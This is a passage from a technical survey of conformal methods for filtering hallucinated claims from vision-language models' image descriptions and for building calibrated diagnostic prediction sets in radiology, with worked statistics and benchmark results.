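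$$P(\text{error total of the kept claims} \leq \lambda) \geq 1-\alpha.$$

With a tolerance of zero, at least 90% of the filtered descriptions should contain no wrong claim. Each calibration description contributes the score of its highest-scoring wrong claim. For example, if a description has claims with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3, and those at 0.6 and 0.3 are wrong, it contributes 0.6. This is the lowest threshold that removes both wrong claims, because the filter keeps only claims that score above the threshold. With 400 calibration descriptions and a risk level of 0.1, the filter's threshold is the 361st smallest of the contributed scores.

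Using an error total as the loss avoids the problem of losses that rise as a filter becomes stricter, because removing a claim can never raise the total. But the threshold depends on the descriptions whose wrong claims score highest on the image check, and every other description loses correct claims as a result. The theorem also covers only the list of claims, so a language model could still introduce an error when it joins them, although it is prompted not to.

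### Descriptions, X-ray reports and invoices

Li and colleagues tested the filter on 500 photographs from COCO, with claims labelled by GPT-4o. They used 400 photographs for calibration and 100 for testing, and averaged the results over 50 random splits. The table shows results with CLIP scores, a risk level of 0.1 and a tolerance of zero. The last column is calculated from the published recall and F1 score, which combines recall with the share of removed claims that were wrong.

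| Model | Descriptions with a wrong claim, before | After | Wrong claims removed | Removed claims that were wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 87.8% | 10.2% | 95.3% | 34% |
| Phi-3.5-vision | 85.0% | 9.4% | 94.5% | 25% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 79.3% | 10.5% | 93.6% | 16% |
| GPT-4o mini | 49.3% | 9.7% | 85.0% | 5% |

In their abstract, Li and colleagues describe the fall from 87.8% as a drop in the error rate of claims, but in their detailed results they report it as the share of descriptions with at least one error. About a third of LLaVA-1.5's individual claims were wrong.

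ConfLVLM meets its target mostly by removing nearly every claim. Li and colleagues compare it with randomly dropping 10% of claims, which catches only 10% of the wrong ones. The baseline's results imply that ConfLVLM removed about 91% of LLaVA-1.5's claims. Dropping 91% at random would give an F1 score of about 0.48, compared with ConfLVLM's 0.50. For GPT-4o mini, the two scores would be 0.099 and 0.100. The guarantee still holds, as it does for prediction sets built from random scores.

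Atabuzzaman and colleagues report that ConfLVLM abstains 57% of the time on LLaVA-1.5, leaving an empty description. An empty description contains no errors and counts as a success, so the 10.2% of descriptions with errors must all come from the other 43%. About 24% of the non-empty descriptions therefore contain a wrong claim.

A higher tolerance keeps more text but weakens the guarantee. With a tolerance of 2 and a risk level of 0.3, the filter removed nothing from GPT-4o mini's descriptions, because they already met that standard even though 49.3% of them contained errors. Llama-3.2's raw descriptions usually had at least 10 claims, and filtering with a tolerance of 3 and a risk level of 0.1 left a median of 4.

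The medical test used 500 chest X-rays from the MIMIC-CXR dataset, each from a different patient, and three models built for medicine. GPT-4o compared each claim with the radiologist's report. The penalty was 3 points for a claim that contradicted the report, 2 for an implausible addition and 1 for a plausible addition. A true finding that the radiologist left out therefore counted as an error. Comparing claims with the report makes the labels strict, but it avoids relying on GPT-4o to read the X-ray.

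Li and colleagues' main results are for MAIRA-2, a radiology model from Microsoft. Its raw reports had a median error total of 7, equivalent to two contradictions and one plausible addition. Coverage matched the target after filtering, but with a tolerance of zero the filter removed at least 85% of claims, even when the target was only 60%. Filtering with scores from BiomedCLIP, a version of CLIP trained on medical images and text, kept more claims than filtering with scores from MAIRA-2's own token probabilities. At a risk level of 0.1, raising the tolerance from 0 to 3 cut the share of empty reports by more than half. But a single contradiction, such as reporting an enlarged heart when the radiologist called it normal, also adds 3 points to the error total.

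The third test used 500 scanned invoices, with 3 points for a wrong number or date. LayoutLMv3, a small model trained on document layout and text, produced the best score. At a risk level of 0.4 and a tolerance of 1, that score preserved about 10% more content than LLaVA-NeXT's own token probabilities. Li and colleagues suggest that small models trained to match images with text are better at this kind of comparison than large generative ones.

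### Abstention as the price of few errors

Xu and colleagues control a more direct quantity, the selective risk, which is the share of wrong claims among those the system asserts:

$$P(\text{claim is wrong} \mid \text{score} \geq \tau).$$

Unlike ConfLVLM's measure, this one gives no credit for withholding claims. The main tests used claims such as "there is a kite" about COCO photographs, half of them true and half naming an absent object. With LLaVA-1.5 and the black-image score, the system asserted only 18% of claims when wrong claims were limited to 5% of those asserted, and 40% when the limit was 20%.

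Part of this abstention is unavoidable because half of the claims are false. Even a perfect score could assert only about 53% of all claims at a 5% error rate, by accepting all the true ones and a few false ones. The 18% is slightly optimistic because it comes from choosing the best threshold on the same 1,440 claims used to measure it. In a larger test with a guarantee, the system asserted 14% of claims at an error limit of 5%, 23% at 10% and 28% at 20%.

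The guarantee comes from testing 17 thresholds, which the developer fixes in advance, much as in *Learn then Test*. It holds with at least 90% confidence across all 17 tests together. Even if no kept calibration claim is wrong, certifying a 10% error rate requires at least 49 kept claims, and certifying 5% requires at least 101. A small calibration set therefore leads to abstention, however good the image check is.

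### Looking again requires a new threshold

Xu and colleagues argue that a system should examine the image more closely before it abstains. Their method, Budgeted Conformal Evidence Acquisition (BCEA), scores a claim about the image again on five overlapping crops and keeps the highest score. If a true claim is about a small object, one of the crops may show the object larger. In one photograph, the score for "there is a kite" rose from 0.08 to 1.30.

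But false claims also get more chances to pass the threshold. If each view had an independent 5% chance of lifting a false claim above it, the chance that at least one of six views would do so is $1 - 0.95^6$, or 26%. The old threshold was calibrated for one view, so it no longer gives any guarantee. Restoring the guarantee requires applying the same second look to the calibration claims and computing a new threshold from the new scores.

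The table compares the share of claims asserted on 3,000 photographs with one claim each, over 300 random splits into calibration and test halves.

| Procedure | Limit 5% | Limit 10% | Limit 20% | Splits where test errors exceeded the limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One look | 14% | 23% | 28% | none |
| Second look, old threshold | 47% | 60% | 80% | all 300 |
| Second look at every claim, new threshold | 7% | 22% | 41% | none |
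| Second look at borderline claims, new threshold | 6% | 32% | 42% | none |

With the old threshold, the system exceeded the error limit in every split and at every limit tested, although it appeared far more useful. Recalibration restored the bound but removed much of the apparent gain in usefulness. In one example at the 10% limit, the threshold had to rise from 0.16 to 0.49.

At the 5% limit, the system asserted less when it looked again. For borderline claims, Xu and colleagues attribute this to the extra statistical caution needed to choose among several definitions of "borderline". When they applied equal caution to the single look, the system asserted only 4%. That explanation does not apply to the second look at every claim, because it used a single policy. The system still asserted only 7% there, probably because crops also raise the scores of false claims, as described above.

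Before seeing the calibration data, the developer also has to fix the rule for when to look again. BCEA does this with numerical limits on the first score, for example between −1 and 1. If the limits were percentiles of the calibration scores, the treatment of each calibration claim would depend on the other claims in the sample, and the proof would fail. A system may decide after each crop whether to continue, as long as the decision depends only on the current claim. Early stopping reduced the average number of crops from 5 to about 4 at the 10% limit, with identical results.

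Taking the maximum score across five crops worked better than averaging the scores. On 360 claims, the maximum gave an AUROC of 0.842, while the average gave 0.817, barely above the 0.807 for the full image alone. Most crops miss a small object, so averaging dilutes the evidence from the crop that shows it. Using CLIP to pick the crops raised the AUROC to 0.852.

Atabuzzaman and colleagues point out that fine-tuning the model or switching to another version also requires a new threshold, including when a commercial service updates its model. Rewriting the yes-or-no prompt would also require one, since the scores may change.

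Testing claims that a model produces itself is closer to real use than testing a balanced list of true and false claims. Xu and colleagues had LLaVA-1.5 describe 1,563 images and picked one mentioned object at random from each description; 20.6% of these mentions were hallucinations. With a guaranteed error limit of 10%, BCEA asserted 34% of the claims, compared with 24% for a single look. At 5%, neither could assert anything, and at 20%, close to the original error rate, a single look asserted slightly more (75% against 74%). The test covered only object names, not colours, actions or positions.

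Results for other models were weaker. Xu and colleagues also certified four models on about 500 claims each from POPE, the benchmark of yes-or-no questions about objects. At a limit of 10%, BCEA asserted 4% of claims with LLaVA-1.5, 1% with LLaVA-NeXT and none with Qwen3-VL or InternVL2. The small calibration samples partly explain these low shares. At a limit of 20%, the shares rose to between 4% and 25%.

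### Which claims the checks can separate

No image check works equally well on every kind of claim. For claims about whether objects exist, Xu and colleagues found AUROCs of 0.808 for the claim's plain likelihood, 0.838 after subtracting the black-image likelihood and 0.879 after a second look. Most of the black-image score's performance comes from the plain likelihood. On the smaller set of 360 claims, ConfLVLM's version of the score, which subtracts the likelihood with no image, did worse than plain likelihood (0.769 against 0.795). With so few claims, each figure has a standard error of about 0.02.

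Xu and colleagues also checked whether a claim's likelihood depends on the part of the image that shows the object. For 800 true claims, they blacked out either the object or an irrelevant area of equal size. In 67% of cases, hiding the object lowered the claim's likelihood more than hiding the irrelevant area did. In the rest, hiding the irrelevant area had at least as much effect, which fits earlier evidence that models often draw on an object's surroundings.

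The black-image score barely separates true from false claims about left and right. If a ball is to the left of a person, the true claim and the false one both mention a ball and a person, so removing the image lowers the likelihood of both. On 996 such claims, half of them true, the AUROC was 0.57. Using a mirrored photograph instead of a black image raised it to 0.77.

The analogous test for "above" and "below" turns the image upside down, and it did no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.50. An upside-down street, unlike a mirrored one, looks different from most photographs the model learned from, so the model's likelihoods stop being informative. A useful intervention has to reverse the truth of the claim while keeping the image plausible. Mirroring may also produce an implausible image when the photograph contains writing.

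Xu and colleagues found no intervention that helped with counting, relative size, colour or which object has which colour. The black-image AUROC for these properties was between 0.50 and 0.58, and the share of answers asserted fell to zero. They consider this correct, because a system should abstain on properties its model cannot perceive.

CLIP's performance also varies with the type of claim. It reached 0.785 on the simple object claims but scored much lower on the more varied claims in full descriptions, as Atabuzzaman and colleagues found. The table shows their results for COCO scenes.

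| Model | AUROC of CLIP | AUROC of the claim's token probability | AUROC of the model's own verdict | Average verdict on right claims | Average verdict on wrong claims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.66 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.61 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
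| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.77 |

CLIP was barely better than chance for four of the five models, which explains why ConfLVLM did little better than random removal with two of them, Phi-3.5 and Llama-3.2. The model's own verdict was clearly better than CLIP for all five. Atabuzzaman and colleagues also tried a score based on how much the model's internal vectors for a claim change between its later layers. This score was close to chance, with AUROCs from 0.49 to 0.58.

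### What the verdict gains, and what the 17% covers

A better score lets a filter keep more of a model's description. Atabuzzaman and colleagues report that, on COCO scenes, IntroConformal left 25% of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions empty, compared with 57% for ConfLVLM. Switching from ConfLVLM to IntroConformal lowered the share from 51% to 13% for Llama-3.2-Vision and to zero for both Qwen models.

ConfLVLM's guarantee is stricter, however. It limits how often a description has any wrong claim, while IntroConformal limits the average share of wrong claims in a description, so one wrong claim among ten counts as 0.1. Their comparison on LLaVA-1.5 still seems fair, because 91% of IntroConformal's filtered descriptions had no wrong claim, against 90% for ConfLVLM. The other scores that Atabuzzaman and colleagues calibrated in the same way as the verdict removed every claim from 64% and 74% of the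 descriptions, so most of the gain comes from the verdict.

The verdict did not help everywhere. On LLaVA-1.5's detailed descriptions of birds, cars and dogs, it had a better AUROC than CLIP (0.77 against 0.66) but removed every claim from 78% of descriptions, compared with 61% for ConfLVLM. AUROC averages over all pairs of correct and wrong claims, so it can be high even when a few wrong claims have very high scores, and those claims raise the threshold.

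The share of wrong claims can rise when a filter removes a right one, so IntroConformal uses the hypothesis tests of *Learn then Test*. With 400 calibration descriptions, a nominal limit of 0.10 and a 10% chance of failure, a single threshold passes if its measured loss is at most

$$0.10 - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/0.1)}{2 \times 400}} \approx 0.10 - 0.054 = 0.046.$$

But the procedure searches up to 20,000 thresholds. Allowing for all of them changes the 0.1 inside the logarithm to 0.1/20,000, which raises the margin from 0.054 to 0.124. Adding 0.124 to 0.046 gives 0.170, the level that Atabuzzaman and colleagues actually guarantee.

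With this many thresholds and 400 descriptions, a guaranteed level of 0.10 would be impossible because the margin alone is larger than 0.10. With 17 thresholds, as in BCEA, the margin would be 0.080, so a measured loss of 0.02 or less would be enough to guarantee 0.10. The correction also assumes that the developer fixes the thresholds in advance, whereas IntroConformal takes them from the calibration scores.

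An emptied description counts as zero loss here too. Atabuzzaman and colleagues interpret the guarantee to mean that at least 83% of the retained claims are right on average, but this doesn't follow. If a quarter of the descriptions are empty, an average loss of 0.17 over all of them allows an average loss of $0.17/0.75$, or about 23%, among the rest. LLaVA-1.5's measured loss was much lower, averaging 0.054 over all descriptions, or about 7% over those with any claims left.

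Even descriptions that remain after filtering lose a lot of correct content. For a photograph of a pizza, LLaVA-1.5 made six claims. The threshold of 0.940 removed two false ones, about cups and a person in the background. It also removed the true claim that a wine glass was on the table, which had a score of 0.927. The only two claims left were that the table had a pizza on a white plate and that the pizza had olives.

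With newer models, filters remove claims more because of statistical caution than because of the models' mistakes. CLIP's choice of which Qwen3-VL claims to remove was nearly random, and 8% of the claims it removed were wrong, so about 8% of all the model's claims were probably wrong before filtering. That is already below the guaranteed 17%, but the verdict filter still removed more than half of the claims because the measured loss had to be at most 0.046.

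### Errors in the calibration labels

All three methods need labels marking which claims are right, and in most of the tests another model provided them. Li and colleagues compared GPT-4o's labels for COCO scenes with those of two people on 1,182 claims and found good agreement, with a correlation of 0.85. Atabuzzaman and colleagues used GPT-5.4 for the detailed descriptions and invoices. One person reviewed 372 of those labels and agreed with 86% of them.

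Some disagreement is unavoidable. In IntroConformal's printed examples, the claim that a scene "captures the camaraderie and teamwork among the players" is labelled wrong, while the claim that a pizza dinner has a "cozy and inviting atmosphere" is labelled right. It is hard to see what in the images would justify the difference.

Atabuzzaman and colleagues tested the effect of random label errors by flipping some calibration labels for LLaVA-1.5's COCO descriptions. They then measured the filter's loss with the original labels.

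| Labels flipped | Threshold | Average loss on test images | Emptied descriptions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0.940 | 0.054 | 25% |
| 5% | 0.956 | 0.012 | 54% |
| 10% | 0.961 | 0.001 | 68% |
| 15% | 0.964 | below 0.001 | 77% |

Random label errors made the filter safer but less useful. Most claims with high scores are right, so flipping labels mainly makes right claims look wrong. With 10% of labels flipped, about 10% of the claims kept by even a perfect filter would be labeled wrong, more than twice the 4.6% allowed. The filter can lower this average only by returning empty descriptions, and at least 54% of descriptions must be empty to reach 4.6%.

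Systematic errors can have the opposite effect. Suppose the labelling model also tends to infer chairs from a dining table, and so accepts half of the wrong claims that the filter keeps. A measured loss of 4.6% would then correspond to a true loss of about 9%. If the labelling model accepted three quarters of those claims, the true loss would be about 18%, above the guaranteed level. Test labels from the same source would hide the problem, as they would with an automatic judge of free-text answers. Atabuzzaman and colleagues list this as a limitation, but their experiment cannot measure its size because it flips labels at random.

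The labelling instructions can introduce their own bias. Li and colleagues told GPT-4o to ignore minor differences in scenes, such as a slotted spoon described as a regular one, but to accept a claim about an X-ray only if the radiologist's report directly supported it. This makes the filter more lenient about scenes than a literal reader would want and more cautious about X-rays than a doctor might need.

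### Whether a model repeats its own error

The AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.82 show that a model checking its own claims doesn't always repeat its mistakes. It may mistake apples for peaches when describing a bowl, then correctly answer no when asked whether the bowl contains peaches. One likely reason is that the yes-or-no prompt leaves out the rest of the description. Each word in a description depends on the words before it as well as the image, so a sentence about a dining table makes the model more likely to mention a chair.

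However, the models' average verdict on their own wrong claims was still between 0.61 and 0.77, so a filter that removed only claims with a verdict below 0.5 would probably keep most of the errors. Calibration corrects for a general tendency to say yes by raising the threshold, to 0.940 for LLaVA-1.5, but it cannot correct for a wrong claim that gets a higher verdict than most right ones.

The filter passed 2.6% of LLaVA-1.5's wrong claims and 21% of Qwen3-VL's. This is partly because Qwen3-VL's threshold could be more lenient, as the model made fewer errors. Qwen3-VL also had the lowest AUROC of the five models, so the mistakes that remain in a better model may be harder for it to detect. Five models with different training are too few to establish a trend.

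*Do LVLMs Know What They Know?* (Ding, Ni and Bi, 2025) also concludes that the models it tested could judge reasonably well what they knew, with substantial room for improvement. It tested three measures on three models and three question sets: token probabilities, stated confidence and agreement between answers.

A CLIP-based checker can share LLaVA-1.5's blind spots, because LLaVA-1.5 uses CLIP as its image encoder. Li and colleagues found that filtering with CLIP still kept more of LLaVA-1.5's claims than filtering with the model's own token probabilities. They suspected a fault in the training that connects the encoder to the language model. The later result for LLaVA-1.5's verdict suggests that the language model does receive useful visual information, but that the likelihood of a claim's wording is a poor way to extract it.

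Atabuzzaman and colleagues compared self-checking only with CLIP, a much smaller model with a different kind of training, so their results don't show whether a model is worse at judging its own claims than another model's. One could test this by having two models of similar ability judge their own and each other's claims. If models repeat their errors when they check themselves, each should score its own wrong claims higher than the other model does, even after allowing for any general tendency to say yes.

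## Evidence from healthcare

A confident error about a medical scan can lead to the wrong treatment, so some radiology benchmarks now score confidence as well as accuracy. Researchers have also built prediction sets for medical images, where the main difficulty is that many important diseases are rare.

### Confidence in radiology benchmarks

The CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India develops Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE), a benchmark of difficult diagnostic cases. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and Kaza, 2025) introduced the first version in September 2025, when the best model got about 30% of cases right and radiologists got 83%. The lab reported in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) that Gemini 3.0 Pro had reached 51% by November, ahead of radiology trainees at 45%.

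RadLE 2.0 also scores confidence. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, 16 models and a panel of radiologists diagnosed 200 cases. The models rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 4 and could also reply "I don't know". A high-confidence answer earns full points if it is right and loses the same number if it is wrong, while "I don't know" scores zero. The radiologists scored 988.7 out of a possible 2,000 points, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758.

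On accuracy alone, the strongest models nearly matched the radiologists, and Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model. Several commercial models lost points for confident misdiagnoses. Open-weight models and models trained for medicine attempted nearly every case and were often wrong, usually with high confidence. The CRASH Lab says several models would have scored much better if they had abstained more often.

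Models with the same total score can make very different numbers of mistakes. With 10 points at stake in each case, 758 points correspond to about 76 more right answers than wrong ones at full confidence. A model could reach that score with 76 right answers and 124 abstentions, or with 138 right answers and 62 confident misdiagnoses. A hospital would probably prefer the first model, since every answer it gives is right.

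The scoring rule also gives models little reason to report moderate confidence. If the deduction matches the reward at every level of the scale, an answer with probability $p$ of being right and $c$ points at stake earns on average

$$pc - (1-p)c = c(2p-1).$$

The expected score is positive whenever $p$ is above 0.5, and it grows with $c$. A model that is 60% sure therefore does best by claiming full confidence. Its expected score is 2 points if it stakes all 10 and 1 point if it stakes 5. The score measures whether a model can tell when it is more likely right than wrong. This is the rule Kalai and colleagues propose, with a confidence target of 0.5.

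A different scoring rule would reward a model for reporting its confidence accurately. Suppose a model reports a confidence $r$ between 0 and 1, and scores $2r - r^2$ if it is right and $-r^2$ if it is wrong. If its probability of being right is $p$, its average score is $2pr - r^2$, which is highest at $r = p$. A model with a 60% chance of being right averages 0.36 if it reports 60% and 0.20 if it reports 100%.

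Human experts can be overconfident too. Gueta (2026), in *80% Confidence, Only 37% Success*, describes a study by the University of Haifa, the Technion and Rambam hospital in which professionals got only about 37% of hard X-ray cases right but remained very confident. A radiologist's certainty is therefore not a safe check on a model's, at least on hard cases.

### Do more accurate systems make more dangerous errors?

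A wrong diagnosis can be harmless if the treatment is the same. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) asked a radiologist to label every wrong option in 200 multiple-choice radiology questions by whether acting on it could plausibly cause meaningful harm, delay or major mismanagement. If a model chooses an option that could, they call it a high-risk error. The questions contain text but no images, so the results concern medical reasoning, not reading scans.

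They tested 34 models under six conditions. They sampled each model's answers repeatedly and calculated confidence from the entropy of those answers, with 1 meaning that every sample picked the same option. Confidence is therefore different from the share of samples that agree. If one divides the entropy by its maximum, as is usual, a confidence of 0.80 on a four-option question corresponds to about 92% of samples picking one option and the rest picking another. The table gives averages over the 34 models, as shares of all questions.

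| What the model received | Accuracy | High-risk errors | High-risk errors with confidence of at least 0.80 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The question alone | 73.5% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| As much retrieved text as would fit | 74.0% | 10.6% | 6.0% |
| Text from a single search | 76.0% | 9.6% | 5.7% |
| A report from a multi-step search | 78.1% | 10.3% | 8.0% |
| A clinician's explanation | 94.1% | 2.6% | 1.6% |
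| The same, with one distracting sentence | 92.5% | 3.5% | 2.3% |

The clinician knew the right answer when writing each explanation, so those two rows show what ideal evidence could do rather than the results a hospital could expect.

The study's results do not support Yesil's (2026) summary of them in *Model Scaling Diverges Clinical Accuracy and Safety in Radiology*, which is that larger models, longer context and more computation raise average accuracy but also raise the risk of high-confidence errors. Filling the context lowered the rate of confident high-risk errors from 8.0% to 6.0% and barely changed accuracy. In a test with eight models, taking a majority vote over repeated answers changed average accuracy and high-risk errors by less than one percentage point. The 34 models differ in training data and architecture as well as size, and Wind and colleagues say that their design cannot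 isolate the effect of any one of these.

The clearest support for the claim is that moving from a single search to a multi-step search raised accuracy by 2.1 points and confident high-risk errors by 2.3 points. Compared with no search, multi-step search left the average rate of these errors unchanged, though the rate rose for 18 models and fell for 14. More accurate models also tended to be more confident when they were wrong, by 0.4 points of confidence for each point of accuracy. This may partly be a selection effect, because better models no longer make the easy mistakes that weaker models would be unsure about.

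Wind and colleagues conclude that confidence is not a reliable signal of dangerous errors. With the question alone, average confidence was 94.9% on right answers and 87.8% on high-risk errors. These averages don't show how well confidence ranks the answers. A threshold could still separate them well if nearly all right answers had a confidence of 100% and nearly all errors were a little lower. The last column of the table is more informative, because it shows the effect of a specific threshold. A system that abstained whenever confidence was below 0.80 would still make two thirds of its high-risk errors, which would fall from 12.0% to 8.0% of questions.

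Asking several models does not solve the problem either. Wind and colleagues took a majority vote among Llama-3.3-70B, Mistral-Large-3 and DeepSeek-R1. The vote was wrong on 14.5% of questions, and on 7.0% all three models picked the same wrong option. When all three received the same search results, the error rate fell to 13.0% but unanimous errors rose to 9.0%. A shared source can lead different models to the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence of a correct answer than it seems.

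The high-risk errors were also concentrated in a few questions. On each of the 15 worst questions, which make up 7.5% of the benchmark, between 18 and 33 of the 34 models chose a high-risk option. These questions produced at least a third of all high-risk errors. A prediction set method could miss the right answer on all 15 and still have 92.5% coverage, above a target of 90%.

### What clinicians report, and how far they agree

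Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, surveyed 75 people who work in medicine or research, including 23 physicians. Of the 75, 37 commonly encountered hallucinations. Respondents mentioned literature reviews most often (38 times), but also patient diagnosis (15) and treatment recommendations (13). Most checked the model's output against other sources.

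Of the 59 who rated the impact of hallucinations, 9 saw none, 22 rated it low, 21 moderate, 5 high and 2 very high. The abstract of a later version of the paper gives 84.7% as the share who thought hallucinations could harm patients. This matches the 50 of 59 who chose any rating above "no impact", so the figure probably includes the 22 who rated the impact low. The sample is too small and too mixed to show how often clinicians encounter hallucinations in practice.

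Kim and colleagues had seven annotators with medical training mark hallucinations in five models' answers about 20 published hospital cases. GPT-4o had the highest hallucination rates, 24.6% when it put events in order and 22.0% when it proposed diagnoses. The annotators found no hallucinations in the diagnoses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. The diagnosis prompt referred to images as well as the case history and laboratory results, but the study did not separate errors about images from errors about text.

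The annotators often disagreed. On a scale from 0 to 1, their agreement was 0.272 on the type of hallucination and 0.347 on the level of clinical risk. In one timeline by GPT-4o, one annotator objected that the model had left out stomach surgery from six years earlier, while two others objected to the timing of visits. Checking the claims the model made would not catch an omission like the missing surgery.

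Disagreement between doctors also affects prediction sets. If a developer calibrates the sets with one doctor's labels, 90% coverage means that they include that doctor's answer 90% of the time, whether or not the answer is correct. The problem is smaller when a biopsy has confirmed the diagnosis.

### Prediction sets for medical images

Most medical work on prediction sets treats diagnosis as classification, where the model assigns probabilities to a fixed list of conditions. *Uncertainty of Vision Medical Foundation Models* (2026) tested several image models on retinal photographs, tissue slides and X-rays. Coverage was at or above the target in every case, and more accurate models tended to produce smaller sets.

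Coverage met or exceeded the target in every case, which is more than the theorem guarantees. With 99 calibration images and a risk level of 0.1, ten independent experiments would all reach 90% coverage only about one time in 500. Either the results average over many splits of the data or the sets are larger than necessary. Some of the tests used regularised adaptive prediction sets (RAPS), a version of the adaptive score that penalises low-ranked options, and adaptive scores often produce coverage above the target.

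The retinal results also show why a low expected calibration error (ECE) is a poor reason to choose a medical model. RETFound-MAE, which was trained on retinal images, had the lowest ECE of five models, at 4.4%, compared with 8.4% for BioMedCLIP. But it also had the highest (worst) average negative log-probability for the right diagnosis, at 1.26, compared with 0.93 for BioMedCLIP. These averages correspond to geometric mean probabilities of about 28% for RETFound-MAE and 39% for BioMedCLIP. Lower probabilities for right answers raise the threshold of a prediction set, so RETFound-MAE's prediction sets would probably be longer.

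Temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw outputs by a constant to make its probabilities more or less extreme, had a similar effect. For a model trained on ordinary photographs, it lowered ECE from 7.5% to 6.1% but raised the average negative log-probability from 0.97 to 1.21. This increase is odd because developers normally choose the constant that minimises the average negative log-probability. Perhaps the constant was fitted on images unlike those in the test.

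A hospital that wants to use a general medical model may have only a few dozen labelled scans, and it needs them both to adapt the model to its own patients and to set the threshold. Using the same scans for both breaks the guarantee, and splitting them leaves too few for either.

*Full Conformal Adaptation of Medical Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses the older, general form of conformal prediction, which doesn't require splitting the labelled data. For each possible diagnosis, the software labels the new scan with that diagnosis, adds it to the scans already labelled, adapts the model on all of them, and checks whether the new scan's score is unusually bad compared with the others. If it isn't, the diagnosis stays in the set. The guarantee holds because the adaptation treats all the scans alike. With 14 possible diagnoses, each patient requires 14 adaptations, which is practical only if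 the adapted part of the model is very small.

Doctors may also want to limit the size of the prediction set. *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes that ordinary prediction sets can be impractically large for some patients and so small for others that they risk a missed diagnosis. If a doctor adjusted the risk level for each patient until the set had two entries, the usual guarantee would no longer hold, because it requires a risk level chosen in advance. The paper instead fixes the size of the set and lets the guaranteed coverage vary with the data.

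The tool for this is an e-value, a number that is never negative and averages at most 1 for the right answer. One can build it from the nonconformity scores:

$$E^y = \frac{(n+1)\,s(x,y)}{S_1 + \dots + S_n + s(x,y)}.$$

The set keeps every diagnosis with $E^y$ below $1/\alpha$, so if it misses the right diagnosis, that diagnosis has an e-value of at least $1/\alpha$. A quantity that equals $1/\alpha$ for a miss and 0 otherwise is therefore never larger than the right diagnosis's e-value, even if the doctor picks $\alpha$ after seeing the scores. Because that e-value averages at most 1, the quantity does too, so misses must be rarer where the stated risk $\alpha$ is lower.

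The flexibility results in a weaker coverage guarantee. In the earlier example with nine calibration scores, the ordinary method listed two options at a risk level of 0.2. With e-values, the same two options have a risk level of about 0.46, so the stated coverage falls from 80% to 54%.

### How many cases one finding needs

Prediction sets can miss every case of a rare disease while average coverage is on target, so a developer may want a separate threshold for each diagnosis. Each threshold needs its own calibration cases, at least 19 at a risk level of 5% and 99 at 1%. With exactly 19 cases, the threshold is the worst of the 19 scores, and about one in seven such calibration sets gives true coverage below 90%. To be 95% confident that true coverage reaches the target, a developer needs enough cases that $(1-\alpha)^n \leq 0.05$, where $\alpha$ is the risk level and $n$ is the number of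 cases.

| Risk level | Cases for a usable threshold | Cases for 95% confidence | Patients to collect, if one in 500 has the disease |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 9 | 29 | 4,500 or 14,500 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 | 9,500 or 29,500 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 | 49,500 or 149,500 |

In all of these cases, the threshold is the worst score in the sample, so a single labelling mistake can determine it. If someone labels a normal scan as a tumour, the model will probably give "tumour" a very low probability for that scan. The threshold for tumours then becomes so lenient that "tumour" appears on most patients' lists.

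At a 5% error rate, the threshold for a group with 12 calibration cases is infinite, because the method would need the 13th smallest of 12 scores. If the groups are diagnoses, a disease with 12 calibration cases appears on every patient's list, even when the scan clearly rules it out. If patients are grouped by something known about them, such as their hospital, a patient from a hospital with 12 calibration cases gets a list of every possible diagnosis. The developer can accept such lists or give up the separate guarantee for each group.

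A risk level of 10% is possible with 12 calibration cases of the disease. Coverage for the disease then averages 12/13, or 92%, though about one calibration set in 15 gives coverage below 80%.

One could also pool the rare disease with a more common one that looks similar. Suppose the pool has 100 calibration cases, 12 of them rare. At a 5% error rate, the threshold is the 96th smallest score, which leaves four cases uncovered. If all four are rare, the sets cover only 8 of the 12 rare cases. The guarantee applies to the pool as a whole, and it extends to the rare disease only as far as the two diseases are equally difficult for the model.

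Several hospitals could combine their cases, but only if scans of the disease are exchangeable across hospitals. They would not be if the hospitals used different scanners or if one clinic saw patients at a later stage. If the developer wants a separate threshold for each of 14 findings at each of ten hospitals, a risk level of 5% requires at least 19 positive cases per finding at each hospital, or 2,660 in total.

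These numbers also matter for regulation. Kim and colleagues point out that an AI tool used as a medical device must meet established rules and newer policies from governments and professional bodies, although the frameworks for AI are less developed than those for other devices. Regulators would find it hard to judge such a tool's coverage figure without knowing how many positive calibration cases it was based on for each finding.

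### Missed diagnoses and unnecessary ones

Ordinary coverage counts every miss equally, even though leaving a collapsed lung out of the prediction set can be fatal and leaving out a healed rib fracture may have no effect on treatment. An unnecessary entry also has drawbacks, such as another scan, a biopsy or a worried patient, but these usually matter less than missing a serious disease.

Conformal risk control can take account of how serious a miss is. The developer gives each diagnosis $y$ a weight $w(y)$ between 0 and 1 and limits the average weighted loss:

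$$E\bigl[w(Y)\,\mathbf{1}\{Y \notin C(X)\}\bigr] \leq \alpha.$$

A larger set can never raise this loss, so the guarantee holds.

However, the result is still an average. Suppose 5% of patients have a collapsed lung, which has a weight of 1, and all other diagnoses have a weight of 0.1. With a limit of 0.01, the sets could miss 20% of the collapsed lungs if they missed nothing else, because $0.05 \times 0.20 = 0.01$. The limit has to be $0.05 \times 0.05 = 0.0025$ to ensure that the sets miss at most 5% of collapsed lungs.

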